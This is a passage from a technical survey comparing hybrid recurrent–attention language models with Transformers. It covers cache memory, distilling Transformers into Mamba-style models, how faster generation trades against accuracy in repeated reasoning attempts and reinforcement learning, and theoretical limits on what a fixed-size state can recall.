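*Kimi Linear* has the best evidence that a hybrid can improve accuracy as well as save memory. It compares three models with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. One used multi-head latent attention (MLA) throughout, one combined MLA with Gated DeltaNet, and one used three Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) layers for each MLA layer. The KDA hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 47.2 for the pure attention model.

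The report describes this as the first time a hybrid with linear attention outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning result is the most relevant to test-time compute, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and rounding errors had caused problems at that stage for MiniMax's M1. The team that invented KDA also chose the recipe, so an outside replication would strengthen the result.

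### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot then scaled the design up almost sixtyfold in K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on KDA and announced in July 2026 (Kimi, 2026). Its model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 layers of gated MLA, which is latent attention with an output gate.

K3.1 Pro followed in October. Kimi calls it a post-trained version of K3, so it inherits the pretrained network. Raschka compared the two configurations and found that K3.1 Pro keeps all 69 KDA layers but replaces full attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reads up to 2,048 earlier positions for each new token. K3.1 Pro, which led open-weight systems on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December 2026, is therefore about three-quarters recurrent, and its attention layers use a method from developers of pure Transformers.

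According to SGLang, each MLA layer of K3 stores 1.125 KB per token on each GPU, so the 24 MLA layers together store 27 KB. If all 93 layers used MLA, they would store 105 KB per token, and a million-token request would take up about 105 GB on each GPU instead of 27 GB.

The 69 KDA layers add 54 MB of state per request on each of eight GPUs. The model's dimensions give the same figure: 69 layers × 96 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 4 bytes is 434 MB, and an eighth of that is 54 MB. The state takes as much memory as about 2,000 tokens of K3's cache, or 0.2% of the total in a request with a million tokens.

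The type of attention can matter as much as the number of attention layers. Using recurrence in 69 of the 93 layers reduces cache growth 3.9-fold. Storing latent vectors, as DeepSeek V3 does, reduces it a further 3.6-fold compared with eight key–value heads per layer, and 43-fold compared with separate keys and values for all 96 heads. K3.1 Pro also stores index keys. If these are as large as those of DeepSeek V3.2, its cache grows by about 34 KB per token, slightly faster than K3's.

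The next table gives the growth of several hybrids' caches, calculated from their published dimensions with 2 bytes per number.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Cache growth per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 70 lightning attention | 10 with shared heads | 40,960 bytes |
| Kimi K3 | 69 KDA | 24 latent | 27,648 bytes |
| Qwen3-Next | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 with shared heads | 24,576 bytes |
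| Kimi Linear | 20 KDA | 7 latent | 8,064 bytes |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 with shared heads | 6,144 bytes |
| EKA-1 | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 latent | 3,840 bytes |

All of these caches grow faster than the cache of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Transformer that would need 3,200 bytes per token at the same precision. At 100,000 tokens, K3 needs about 3.2 GB including its state, more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. So a model with recurrent layers doesn't necessarily use less memory than a well-compressed Transformer. But a hybrid could also merge tokens, share caches between layers or store fewer bits, and the savings would then multiply.

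### EKA-1

The last model in the table, EKA-1, came out in December 2026 and shows how far a hybrid can limit memory growth during long outputs. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* describes it as a model for Indian languages, code and reasoning, with 26.3 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active per token. Its 52 layers are divided like Nemotron 3 Nano's, but its six attention layers store one latent vector of 320 numbers per token instead of keys and values.

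A sequence of 65,536 tokens needs about 0.26 GiB of memory. The six attention layers each cache 320 two-byte numbers per token, for a total of 0.23 GiB. The cache grows with sequence length, and at this length it takes up roughly nine-tenths of the memory even with so few attention layers. The states of the 23 Mamba-2 layers take up the rest.

With 100 simultaneous requests, the average time per generated token rose by only 23% when outputs grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Memory traffic explains most of this increase. At each step the GPU reads about 53 GB of weights, since 100 requests together use nearly all the experts, and it reads and writes about 5 GB of recurrent states. The attention caches add less than 1 GB on average over a short output and 13 GB over a long one, so the total rises from 59 to 71 GB, or 21%. If the 23 Mamba-2 layers used the same latent attention as the other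 six, the total would roughly double instead.

The 23% therefore depends on the batch size as well as the architecture. With more requests at once, the caches would make up a larger share of the traffic, and the time per token would rise more steeply.

At 64,000 generated tokens, EKA-1 had the highest throughput of all the models Soket AI tested. Its throughput was 1.2 times that of Nemotron 3 Nano with one serving program, vLLM, and 2.3 times with another, SGLang. The difference in memory traffic between the two models would explain a ratio of about 1.2, so the larger ratio probably reflects how well SGLang runs each model.

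EKA-1 compares less favourably on accuracy. It had the best score of eight models on HumanEval, a programming test, with 95.1%. But on the mathematics test MATH-500 it scored 92.2%, ahead of only one of the others, while Nemotron 3 Nano scored 97.6%. Soket AI points out that most of the competing models had been trained with reinforcement learning and EKA-1 had not.

### Switching between mechanisms along the text

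In all of these models, every token passes through the same mixture of layers. Li and colleagues instead built Oryx, in which every layer can work as either attention or a recurrence and can switch between the two partway through a text.

Each Oryx layer computes one key and one value per token and uses them both to extend a KV cache and to update a recurrent state. In attention mode the layer reads from the cache, and in recurrent mode it reads from the state. The two modes share keys, values and most other weights. Only the queries need separate weights, because a model with shared query weights did worse. Training splits each text into 128-token chunks and picks a mode for each chunk at random, with an average of three recurrent chunks for every attention chunk.

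Li and colleagues tested the model when it reads a text in one mode, then switches to the other to read and answer the question. These are the average accuracies of the 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba-2 version on the six fact-finding tests and on three tests that hide an item in filler text.

| Model | Mode for the text | Mode for question and answer | Finding facts | Hidden items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
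| Transformer | attention | attention | 42.6 | 94.8 |
| Mamba-2 | recurrent | recurrent | 30.4 | 46.5 |
| Oryx | recurrent | attention | 43.9 | 85.1 |
| Oryx | attention | recurrent | 30.5 | 36.7 |

In the fact-finding tests, Oryx switched to attention for only the last 2.5% of the tokens and still matched the Transformer. Using attention for the text and recurrence for the answer gave no benefit. Exact recall apparently depends on having the full record available when the question arrives, and little on how the model processed the text before then. Copying hidden strings exactly was harder for Oryx. On the hardest of the three hidden-item tests, it scored 58%, compared with 95% for the Transformer.

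Li and colleagues suggest that a model could write its reasoning in recurrent mode and then switch to attention for the answer. Each step of the reasoning would then take constant time, because the layers would add to the cache without reading it. They haven't tried this on long reasoning, and all their tests used texts of about 2,000 tokens. The method also wouldn't solve the memory problem, because a model that may switch later has to store both the state and a full cache in every layer. A GPU could therefore hold no more sequences than with a Transformer.

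### Two memories and more choices

Hybrids are harder to run than either pure design because their two kinds of memory scale differently. In K3, state memory grows with the number of active requests, and cache memory with the number of tokens cached. If a server reserves a fixed region for each, its operator has to guess the mix of short and long requests in advance. Many short requests fill the state region while cache space sits idle, and a few long ones fill the cache region and leave state space unused.

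SGLang offers an optional memory pool shared by recurrent states and attention caches. It allocates 54 MB blocks for states from one end and small pages for caches from the other, and either can use the free space between them. When a finished request leaves a gap, SGLang moves a block from the edge to fill it. Reusing the work done on a shared prompt is also more complicated, because a recurrent layer overwrites its state at every token and the server has to save copies at chosen points. These engineering problems have known solutions, but a pure Transformer or a purely recurrent model has only one kind of memory to plan for.

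Developers also have more to tune, because they have to choose the ratio and placement of the layers, the kinds of recurrence and attention, and a way of encoding position, and these choices interact. Li and colleagues found that one kind of normalisation should apply only to the Gated DeltaNet side of their model. When they assigned one mode to each whole training text instead of one to each chunk, the training loss looked the same, but at some model sizes predictions became far worse after a switch from recurrence to attention.

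The evidence for hybrids is also weaker than the number of successful models suggests, because most published comparisons are between whole products and don't isolate the effect of the recurrent layers. The Qwen team reported that Qwen3-Next processed long texts more than ten times as fast as Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-32B uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-Next uses only 3 billion. Kimi says K3 has 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, and attributes the gain to a combination of KDA, new connections between layers, sparser experts, and better training and data.

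Waleffe and colleagues' study and *Kimi Linear* do isolate the effect of architecture, and both favour hybrids. But they covered models of 8 and 48 billion parameters, and K3 is 58 times as large as the bigger one. MiniMax found the weakness in its own hybrid only after scaling up.

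## Does faster generation yield more correct answers for the same cost?

A model that generates tokens more cheaply can make more attempts at a problem in the same time, but each attempt may be less likely to succeed. Suppose a Transformer solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, while a recurrent model solves it in only 25% but runs three times as fast. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

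coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The recurrent model makes 12 attempts in the time the Transformer takes to make 4. Coverage is 1 − 0.75¹² = 0.97 for the recurrent model and 1 − 0.70⁴ = 0.76 for the Transformer.

Any speed advantage above 24% would make up for the recurrent model's lower success rate, so it doesn't need to be three times as fast. If it makes r attempts for each of the Transformer's, the two are equally likely to produce at least one correct answer when 0.75ʳ = 0.70, which gives r = ln 0.70 / ln 0.75 = 1.24.

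### When extra attempts stop helping

The formula assumes that every problem is equally hard, which favours the faster model. Suppose instead that each model solves some problems in half of its attempts and never solves the others. If the Transformer can solve 60% of the problems and the recurrent model 50%, their average success rates are still 0.30 and 0.25. The table compares their coverage over the same amount of time, with the recurrent model making three attempts for each one the Transformer makes.

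| Time, in Transformer attempts | Equal problems: Transformer | Equal problems: recurrent | Some out of reach: Transformer | Some out of reach: recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

When the recurrent model can't solve some of the problems, its speed gives it a lead only at small time budgets. With more time, the Transformer overtakes it, and generating even faster can't help the recurrent model because its coverage has already levelled off.

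Attempts can also depend on one another. A search system may branch several ways from the same partial solution, and a mistake in that partial solution can make all of its branches fail. In the extreme case, the recurrent model's 12 attempts come from four partial solutions, each of which determines the result of its three branches. Coverage then falls to that of 4 independent attempts, 1 − 0.75⁴ = 0.68, which is below the Transformer's 0.76.

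Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. A good verifier can find the correct answer, but without one, a random choice among the recurrent model's attempts is right 25% of the time, however many there are. A majority vote can do better or worse, because more attempts make it more likely to select the model's most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose the Transformer is right in 30% of its attempts, both models give the same wrong answer in 28% of theirs, and their other mistakes are all different. With enough attempts, the vote will almost certainly select the correct answer for the Transformer and the wrong one for the recurrent model.

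### Turning a Transformer into a recurrent model

Testing this trade-off requires recurrent models that can reason. Developers have trained few of these from scratch, apart from large production hybrids such as Kimi K3. Researchers made most of the recurrent and hybrid reasoning models in papers by converting Transformers through distillation.

The conversion can reuse most of the original weights, because Mamba layers have counterparts to attention's queries, keys and values. In *Thinking Slow, Fast*, Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025) copied the query, key and value matrices from Llama models into Mamba layers and left the feed-forward parts unchanged. Only the parameters that control the step size and the decay were new. The team kept attention in some layers, then trained the whole hybrid model to reproduce the Transformer's output.

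For purely recurrent models, Paliotta and colleagues adapted a method called MOHAWK, which has three stages:

1. Match the mixing matrices. The softmax weights of an attention layer form a matrix, and the masked product of a Mamba-2 layer's queries and keys forms an equivalent one. Training brings the two closer together.
2. Match the hidden states. Each recurrent layer receives the output of the Transformer's preceding layer and learns to produce what the corresponding Transformer layer produces. Because the input comes from the original model, errors in one layer don't disturb the training of the next.
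3. Match the outputs. The complete new model learns to give each possible next token the same probability as the Transformer does.

How well conversion works depends on the starting point. In *Attention to Mamba* (2026), Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple converted Pythia-1B, an older Transformer, into a model with no attention. When they distilled it directly into a standard Mamba architecture, perplexity stayed above 100. Their better method uses linear attention as an intermediate step. It first trains a small function φ in each layer so that weights based on φ(q)·φ(k) imitate the softmax, then uses the result to initialize a Mamba-2 layer and continues training on ordinary text. With 10 billion training tokens, compared with 300 billion for the original, the new model reached a perplexity of 14.01, while the Transformer's was 13.86.

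The difference was larger on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.7%. In about 80% of the passages, the missing word appears earlier in the text, so the test largely measures recall.

Moudgil and colleagues also measured generation speed on an A100 GPU, using the fastest batch size they tried for each model. The recurrent model ran at 0.66 times the Transformer's speed with prompts of about 1,000 tokens and 8.5 times its speed at 16,000. The Transformer ran in a general-purpose library, which probably exaggerates the recurrent model's advantage. But the recurrent model's throughput was still doubling with each doubling of the batch size when the test stopped at 32 sequences. None of the paper's benchmarks involves long reasoning, so we can't tell from these results how many correct answers the extra speed would produce.

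### Many short attempts

Paliotta and colleagues tested that directly. They distilled Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into hybrid and purely recurrent versions, using only 8 billion tokens for each. The models then made many attempts at competition problems from MATH and school-level word problems from GSM8K.

The converted models had slightly lower coverage than the originals for the same number of attempts, but usually had higher coverage for the same amount of time, and they reached the same quality up to 2.5 times faster. To check whether extra mathematical training data explained these gains, the team also fine-tuned the Llama models on that data, but this made almost no difference.

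With majority voting, however, the Llama models were more accurate than the other models of the same size when the time budget was large, as in the example where some problems are out of reach. The 3-billion-parameter hybrid was still both faster and more accurate than the 1-billion-parameter Llama. For tasks without a verifier, it may therefore be better to use the speed advantage to run a larger model than to collect more votes from a small one.

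The speed difference was largest when generating 512 attempts of 512 tokens each on an H100, after a 512-token prompt. The 3-billion-parameter hybrid took 11.6 seconds. Llama ran out of memory at that batch size, so it generated two batches of 256, which took 58.8 seconds in total.

The architecture probably accounts for only part of this fivefold difference. Llama 3.2 3B stores 114,688 bytes of cache per token, so by the formulas for decoding time, two batches of 256 need at least 9 seconds. The measured time was more than six times that. If good serving software reached 20 to 50% of peak speed, Llama would take between 18 and 44 seconds, and the hybrid would be 1.5 to 3.8 times as fast instead of 5.1. All the attempts also started from the same prompt, whose cache a server could store once instead of 512 times. Paliotta and colleagues acknowledge that their Transformer lacked such optimisations,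 but add that comparable ones weren't yet available for Mamba and that longer outputs would favour their models more.

### M1 and longer reasoning

The next test used longer reasoning and a faster Transformer baseline. In *M1* (unrelated to MiniMax-M1), Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) turned Llama 3.2 3B into a hybrid reasoning model in which 6 of the 28 layers use attention. After distillation, they fine-tuned the model on ordinary mathematics solutions, then on 8 billion tokens of reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 and models derived from it, and finally applied reinforcement learning. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose at every stage, but all of the gains on AIME 2024 came from the last two stages.

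| After this stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 38% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 45% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | 74% | 17% |
| Reinforcement learning | 82% | 23% |

Copying the Transformer's behaviour therefore gave the model little ability to solve hard problems. Most of that ability came from later training on reasoning, which took far more data and effort than the conversion would suggest. When Wang and colleagues distilled a Transformer that could already reason, the resulting model scored only 38% on MATH-500, even after fine-tuning on the same 8 billion tokens of reasoning. They suspect this was too little data to transfer the skill.

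DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning Transformer half M1's size, did slightly better than M1 on most tests. It scored 83.9% on MATH-500 against M1's 81.7%, 28.9% on AIME 2024 against 23.0%, and 23.5% on AIME 2025 against 22.0%. It was also trained on over a trillion tokens of mathematics, while M1's whole training process used fewer than 50 billion tokens.

In the speed tests, the Transformers ran on vLLM. M1 was about three times as fast as Llama 3.2 3B when each generated 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens. M1's best throughput was 15,169 tokens per second, about twice the smaller Transformer's 7,263.

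Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of M1 and a Transformer over the same generation time. They assumed that every attempt was about 8,000 tokens long and estimated that each one took M1 0.54 seconds of GPU time and the Transformer 1.13 seconds. In the time the Transformer needed for 16 attempts, M1 could make 33 and take a majority vote among them, which gave it higher accuracy on AIME 2025. When each model made one attempt and the team varied the attempt's maximum length, M1 was more accurate for the same time at four of the five lengths.

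These seconds measure GPU time used, not how long a user waits. A GPU reaches such throughput only while it generates hundreds of sequences at once, and each sequence takes far longer than half a second to finish. The calculation also assumes that every attempt runs to its maximum length, so it would be wrong if one model tended to stop earlier than the other. The comparison shows that a hybrid's faster generation can make up for slightly lower accuracy when there is enough work to fill a large batch. But the two models were also trained differently, so the comparison can't show how much the change of architecture reduced accuracy.

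### Lower gains from longer reasoning

Other studies found a larger disadvantage for recurrent models. The workshop paper *Test-Time Scaling Meets Associative Memory* (Chaudhry, Kulkarni and Pehlevan, 2025) reports that models such as Mamba improve with more test-time compute, but consistently less than Transformers. The shortfall correlated with weaker associative recall. *Rethinking Sequence Models* (Kulkarni, 2025), a master's thesis that builds on this work, found that using attention in 15 to 25% of the layers greatly improved mathematical reasoning.

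These results are compatible with those of Paliotta and colleagues, because a model can gain less accuracy from each extra token and still gain more per second if it generates tokens fast enough. But the results also suggest that the accuracy gap may widen as reasoning gets longer, which is also when the recurrent model saves the most time. Kulkarni adds that converted models rarely recover all of their teacher's performance, so it is hard to tell whether a shortfall comes from the architecture or from an imperfect conversion.

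Those losses can be severe. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger et al., 2026) reports that earlier converted models often match their teachers on knowledge tests but fall short when they have to write out mathematics or code. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak et al., 2026) tested several of these models. The RADLADS team's RWKV conversion of Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.0% on MATH-500, compared with 76.4% for the original. *RADLADS* had reported that quality stayed close to the original's, but that evidently doesn't hold for this kind of task.

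Raje and colleagues attribute the problem to the text used in distillation. The distilled model normally trains on text it didn't write, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. When it generates text, a wrong token changes both the text and the recurrent state, which affect everything it generates next. The model may drift until it repeats itself or writes about something unrelated.

The remedy is to train the new model on reasoning it generates itself, with the original Transformer grading every token. The attempts start at 512 tokens, and their length doubles whenever progress stalls, up to about 32,000. After 400 million tokens of this training, a hybrid made from Qwen3-4B scored 33.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 17.5% for a version trained on the same amount of text generated by the Transformer.

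The table shows the results after 2 billion tokens for two hybrids, each of which kept a quarter of its attention layers.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, eight attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8% | 86.7% | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Hybrid from Qwen3-4B | 52.5% | 80.0% | 40.4% | 63.3% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 73.3% | 83.3% | 67.9% | 83.3% |
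| Hybrid from MiMo-7B-RL | 65.4% | 83.3% | 47.5% | 73.3% |

The simple coverage formula can be far from reality. With a success rate of 52.5%, it predicts that eight attempts would solve 99.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. The Qwen3 hybrid solved 80.0% and failed all eight attempts on the rest.

At high load, the hybrids generated about twice as many tokens per second as the Transformers. This speedup doesn't make up for the Qwen3 hybrid's lower accuracy on AIME 2025, where it needed eight attempts to match what the Transformer achieved with one. On AIME 2024, the MiMo hybrid matched the Transformer's coverage when both made eight attempts. It would reach that coverage in about half the time, unless the Transformer had already reached it with fewer attempts. AIME scores were still rising when training ended, so a longer conversion might narrow the gap.

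Both hybrids still have a growing cache. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of a model whose memory stays constant. They replaced each attention layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with an mLSTM and an attention window covering the first four and the latest 512 tokens. With one attempt per problem, the new model solved 83.1% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 91.4% for the original. By the simple formula, it would have to be 1.4 times as fast to break even, or faster if there are some problems it can't solve in any number of attempts. However, HumanEval solutions are short, so this test puts little strain on the recurrent memory.

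### A matched test with 32 billion parameters

*Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2026) is the most informative comparison so far, because it gives both architectures the same training and measures the time they actually take. The team replaced half of the attention layers in Qwen3-32B with Gated KalmaNet, a recurrent layer, then trained both the hybrid and the original Transformer on reasoning data. Both models ran on vLLM with eight H200 GPUs, using the fastest settings for each.

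The comparison uses the time each model took to produce a certain number of correct attempts at AIME 2025, rather than tokens per second. At a threshold of 60%, for example, correct attempts make up 60% of all the attempts requested. The table shows how many times as fast the hybrid was as the Transformer, so a value below 1 means the Transformer was faster. The last column covers only the 15 hardest of the 30 problems.

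| Attempts requested | To 60% correct | To 80% correct | To finish all | To finish all, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 0.96 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.39 |
| 720 | 0.87 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| 960 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| 1,200 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| 1,440 | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.59 |

With 480 or 720 attempts, the Transformer reached the 60% threshold before the hybrid because the first correct attempts to finish are short, and at short lengths the recurrent state causes more memory traffic than the cache it replaces. With 960 or more attempts, both models filled their cache memory and some requests had to wait. The Transformer's memory filled sooner and the waiting slowed it more, so the hybrid reached every threshold first.

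The Transformer was correct on 83.3% of attempts, and the hybrid was correct on 83.2% at its normal setting. Gated KalmaNet computes its output with an iterative solver. The table shows a faster setting with fewer iterations, which lowered accuracy to 82.2%. The hybrid's median attempt was longer than the Transformer's (14,300 tokens compared with 13,100), so it didn't save time by writing less.

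This hybrid's faster generation does yield more correct answers for the same cost, but the gain is modest. Its decoding throughput is up to 2.3 times the Transformer's at a context of 128,000 tokens, but it finished these attempts only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast because most were much shorter than that. Half of its layers still use attention, so its cache can shrink by no more than half. A model with fewer attention layers could gain more if it stayed as accurate. The hybrids of Raje and colleagues, which kept attention in only a quarter of their layers, did not stay as accurate, but they were much smaller and were converted by a different method, so the number of attention layers may not be the reason.

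The Transformer in this test also had an ordinary cache with shared heads. The hybrid would have saved less memory relative to a Transformer with one of DeepSeek's heavily compressed caches.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers also generate huge numbers of attempts when training reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each training problem, a program scores them, and developers update the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Wang and colleagues had M1 make eight attempts per problem, each up to 32,000 tokens long.

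Generating the attempts usually takes most of the training time. Wang and colleagues cite measurements from DeepScaleR, a project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Transformer, in which generation took more than three times as long as updating the weights. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports even larger shares with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, at 91% of the total time for a mathematics model and 84% for a code model.

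Faster generation shortens only part of the process, so the overall speedup is smaller. If generation takes 3 hours and the update takes 1 hour, generating 1.4 times as fast cuts the total from 4 hours to 3.1, which makes the whole process 1.27 times as fast. If generation took 91% of the total time, the same improvement would make the whole process 1.35 times as fast.

A few very long attempts can reduce the benefit further. In a simple setup, the update can't begin until the last attempt finishes, and by then most of the GPUs are idle. The GPU still working may have only one or two sequences left, and a constant-size state saves little time with so few.

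NVIDIA's experience confirms that recurrent layers don't remove the generation bottleneck. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a large hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, with generation and weight updates running at the same time. Generation was still usually slower, mainly because a few attempts were very long. NVIDIA sped it up by a factor of 1.46 with speculative decoding, in which the model itself drafted five tokens at a time.

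Transformers can use speculative decoding too, so developers can get part of the saving without changing the architecture. *EfficientRollout* (2026), which adapts speculative decoding to reinforcement learning, reports that generation took up to 24.2% less time and the complete process up to 15.6% less. Fixing ordinary software problems can increase speed more than changing the architecture. Mamba generated text five times as fast after Wang and colleagues fixed an incompatibility in their training program, while M1 was three times as fast as a Transformer.

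Developers could also use faster generation to train on longer attempts instead of finishing training sooner. When Wang and colleagues limited M1's attempts to 4,096 tokens during reinforcement learning, it scored below 7.5% on AIME 2025. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, it scored up to 22.5%.

The savings from using a recurrent or hybrid model throughout a full training run are still only estimates. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect their hybrid to speed up reinforcement learning because it produces correct attempts faster, but they measured that speed on a trained model with fixed weights. Wang and colleagues did train M1 with reinforcement learning, but only for 50 steps and without a matching run on a Transformer.

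## How much a fixed-size state can remember during long reasoning

Chaudhry and colleagues found that recurrent models gained less from long reasoning, and these smaller gains went along with weaker associative recall, the ability to retrieve the value that appeared earlier with a given key. Any fixed-size state must lose information if the text gets long enough, but it is less clear whether this already matters within the 10,000 to 100,000 tokens of a long reasoning trace.

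### Counting what a state can distinguish

A state of B bits can take at most 2ᴮ different values. If there are more than 2ᴮ possible texts, at least two of them leave the model in the same state, and its later output cannot depend on which of the two it read.

A state needs at least 33,219 bits, or about 4 kilobytes, to give the correct number for every name in a phone book of 1,000 names, each with a random ten-digit number. xLSTM 7B's state of 134 MB has 1.07 billion bits, enough by this count for 32 million entries.

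Real models fail much sooner. The Mamba models of Waleffe and colleagues already did much worse than the Transformer on phone books of about 1,000 tokens, as Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025) note in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*.

### Interference between keys

One reason is that overlapping keys interfere with one another. A query q returns Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ, so every key that isn't orthogonal to q adds some of its value to the result. At most d directions can be orthogonal to one another in d dimensions, so a matrix memory with keys of d entries can hold at most d keys without interference.

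Suppose a plain linear attention layer has keys with two entries. It stores 2 under (1, 0) and 3 under (0, 1), which uses both independent directions. Storing 5 under (0.6, 0.8) then changes the state from (2, 3) to (5, 7).

| Query | Correct value | Result with two pairs stored | Result with three pairs stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | not yet stored | 8.6 |

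The delta rule reduces these errors. It returns the correct value, 5, for the third key, but 2.84 and 4.12 instead of 2 and 3 for the first two. No update rule can get all three right, because the third key is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. A state that returns 2 and 3 for the first two keys must return 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 for the third.

In xLSTM 7B, keys have 256 entries, so each head can store up to 256 keys without interference. But language models can tolerate some interference, because they only have to score the right token higher than any other token. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/16, and many of the resulting errors cancel out.

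Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues calculate how much this tolerance helps in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026). For a simplified one-layer Mamba without gates, they prove that the state size needed to recall facts with high probability grows in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Perfect recall is possible, but their simplest construction for it needs as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary.

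Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured the constant. They trained small models to read random key–value pairs and return the value for each key. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Changing the number of parameters or heads made little difference at a fixed state size. Half of the vocabulary served as values, so each value carried 12 bits, and the models stored less than half a bit per number in the state.

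A fixed-size state can still hold thousands of pairs. When Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a single DeltaNet layer 4,096 pairs in a text of about 16,000 tokens, it retrieved 3,442 of them. Its state was the size they use in a 340-million-parameter language model. They found a ratio of one pair per 36 numbers in the state for a vocabulary of 32,768. One layer of xLSTM 7B has about a million numbers in its state, so it could hold about 29,000 pairs if the ratio also applies to the mLSTM and if training taught the layer to use its capacity.

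### Why more reasoning can't restore lost text

Wen and colleagues prove that a chain of thought can't make up for a state that is too small. Suppose one computer runs the model over a text and sends only the resulting state to a second computer, which adds a question and lets the model reason for any number of steps. Everything the model then writes depends only on that state and the question. For the model to answer every possible question about the text, the state would have to contain all the information in the text.

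The theorem covers four tasks:

- finding the token at a given position
- finding the token that followed a given token
- completing a phrase that appeared earlier
- judging whether a token occurred more than a given number of times

If a recurrent model's memory grows more slowly than its input, the model fails at all four once the input is long enough, however long it reasons. A Transformer with a fixed number of parameters can solve them. The proof assumes that the question comes after the text and that the model can't reread the text.

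Some problems that don't look like memory tests still require recall. One is deciding whether a network is a tree, meaning that exactly one path connects any two points. Suppose the input first attaches each of many numbered points to one of two hubs, and its last line joins two consecutively numbered points. If those points belong to different hubs, the line connects the two halves and the network is a tree. If they share a hub, the line closes a loop. The last line could join any such pair, so a model has to keep one bit for every point.

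Chain of thought still helps recurrent models. Wen and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that it lets them solve problems they otherwise couldn't. The remaining gap with Transformers closes if the model also has either a function that searches the earlier text for a pattern and copies the match to the end, or a single Transformer layer on top of its recurrent ones. With either addition, a recurrent model can solve any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

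Ren, Li and Liu (2025) found in *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning* that a Mamba model can copy its input accurately if the model's size grows in proportion to the input, but it then loses its efficiency advantage. They also modelled chains of thought as dynamic programming, in which each step builds on earlier partial results. For arbitrary problems of this kind, Mamba's total computation is comparable to a Transformer's. It can be lower if the problem is local, meaning that each step needs only nearby results.

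*To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for long answers. After reading a problem, a model with fixed memory is in one of a limited number of states, so it can give only a limited number of different answers. If the task is to add longer and longer numbers, there will eventually be more possible sums than the model can give. The same limit applies to Transformers in which every layer uses a sliding window. But by this argument alone, xLSTM 7B's state would be too small only for sums of more than 300 million digits, so the theorem gives little indication of where a real model starts to fail.

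### Scores on retrieval tests

Lahoti and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models from their Mamba-3 experiments, all trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. In SWDE and FDA, the model has to extract particular details from documents. In SQuAD and TriviaQA, it answers questions using a supporting text, and in the needle test, it has to find a number hidden in ordinary text. The hybrids have five recurrent layers for each attention layer. All scores are percentages.

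| Model | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Needle, 2,048 tokens | Needle, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 46.6 | 67.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7 | 28.3 | 40.0 | 63.5 | 93.8 | 49.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 40.1 | 64.5 | 95.4 | 50.6 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 58.2 | 71.0 | 45.6 | 66.1 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
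| Mamba-3 hybrid | 58.5 | 65.9 | 47.0 | 64.8 | 100.0 | 9.4 |
| Mamba-3 hybrid with extra normalisation | 58.6 | 52.4 | 47.3 | 65.7 | 100.0 | 96.0 |

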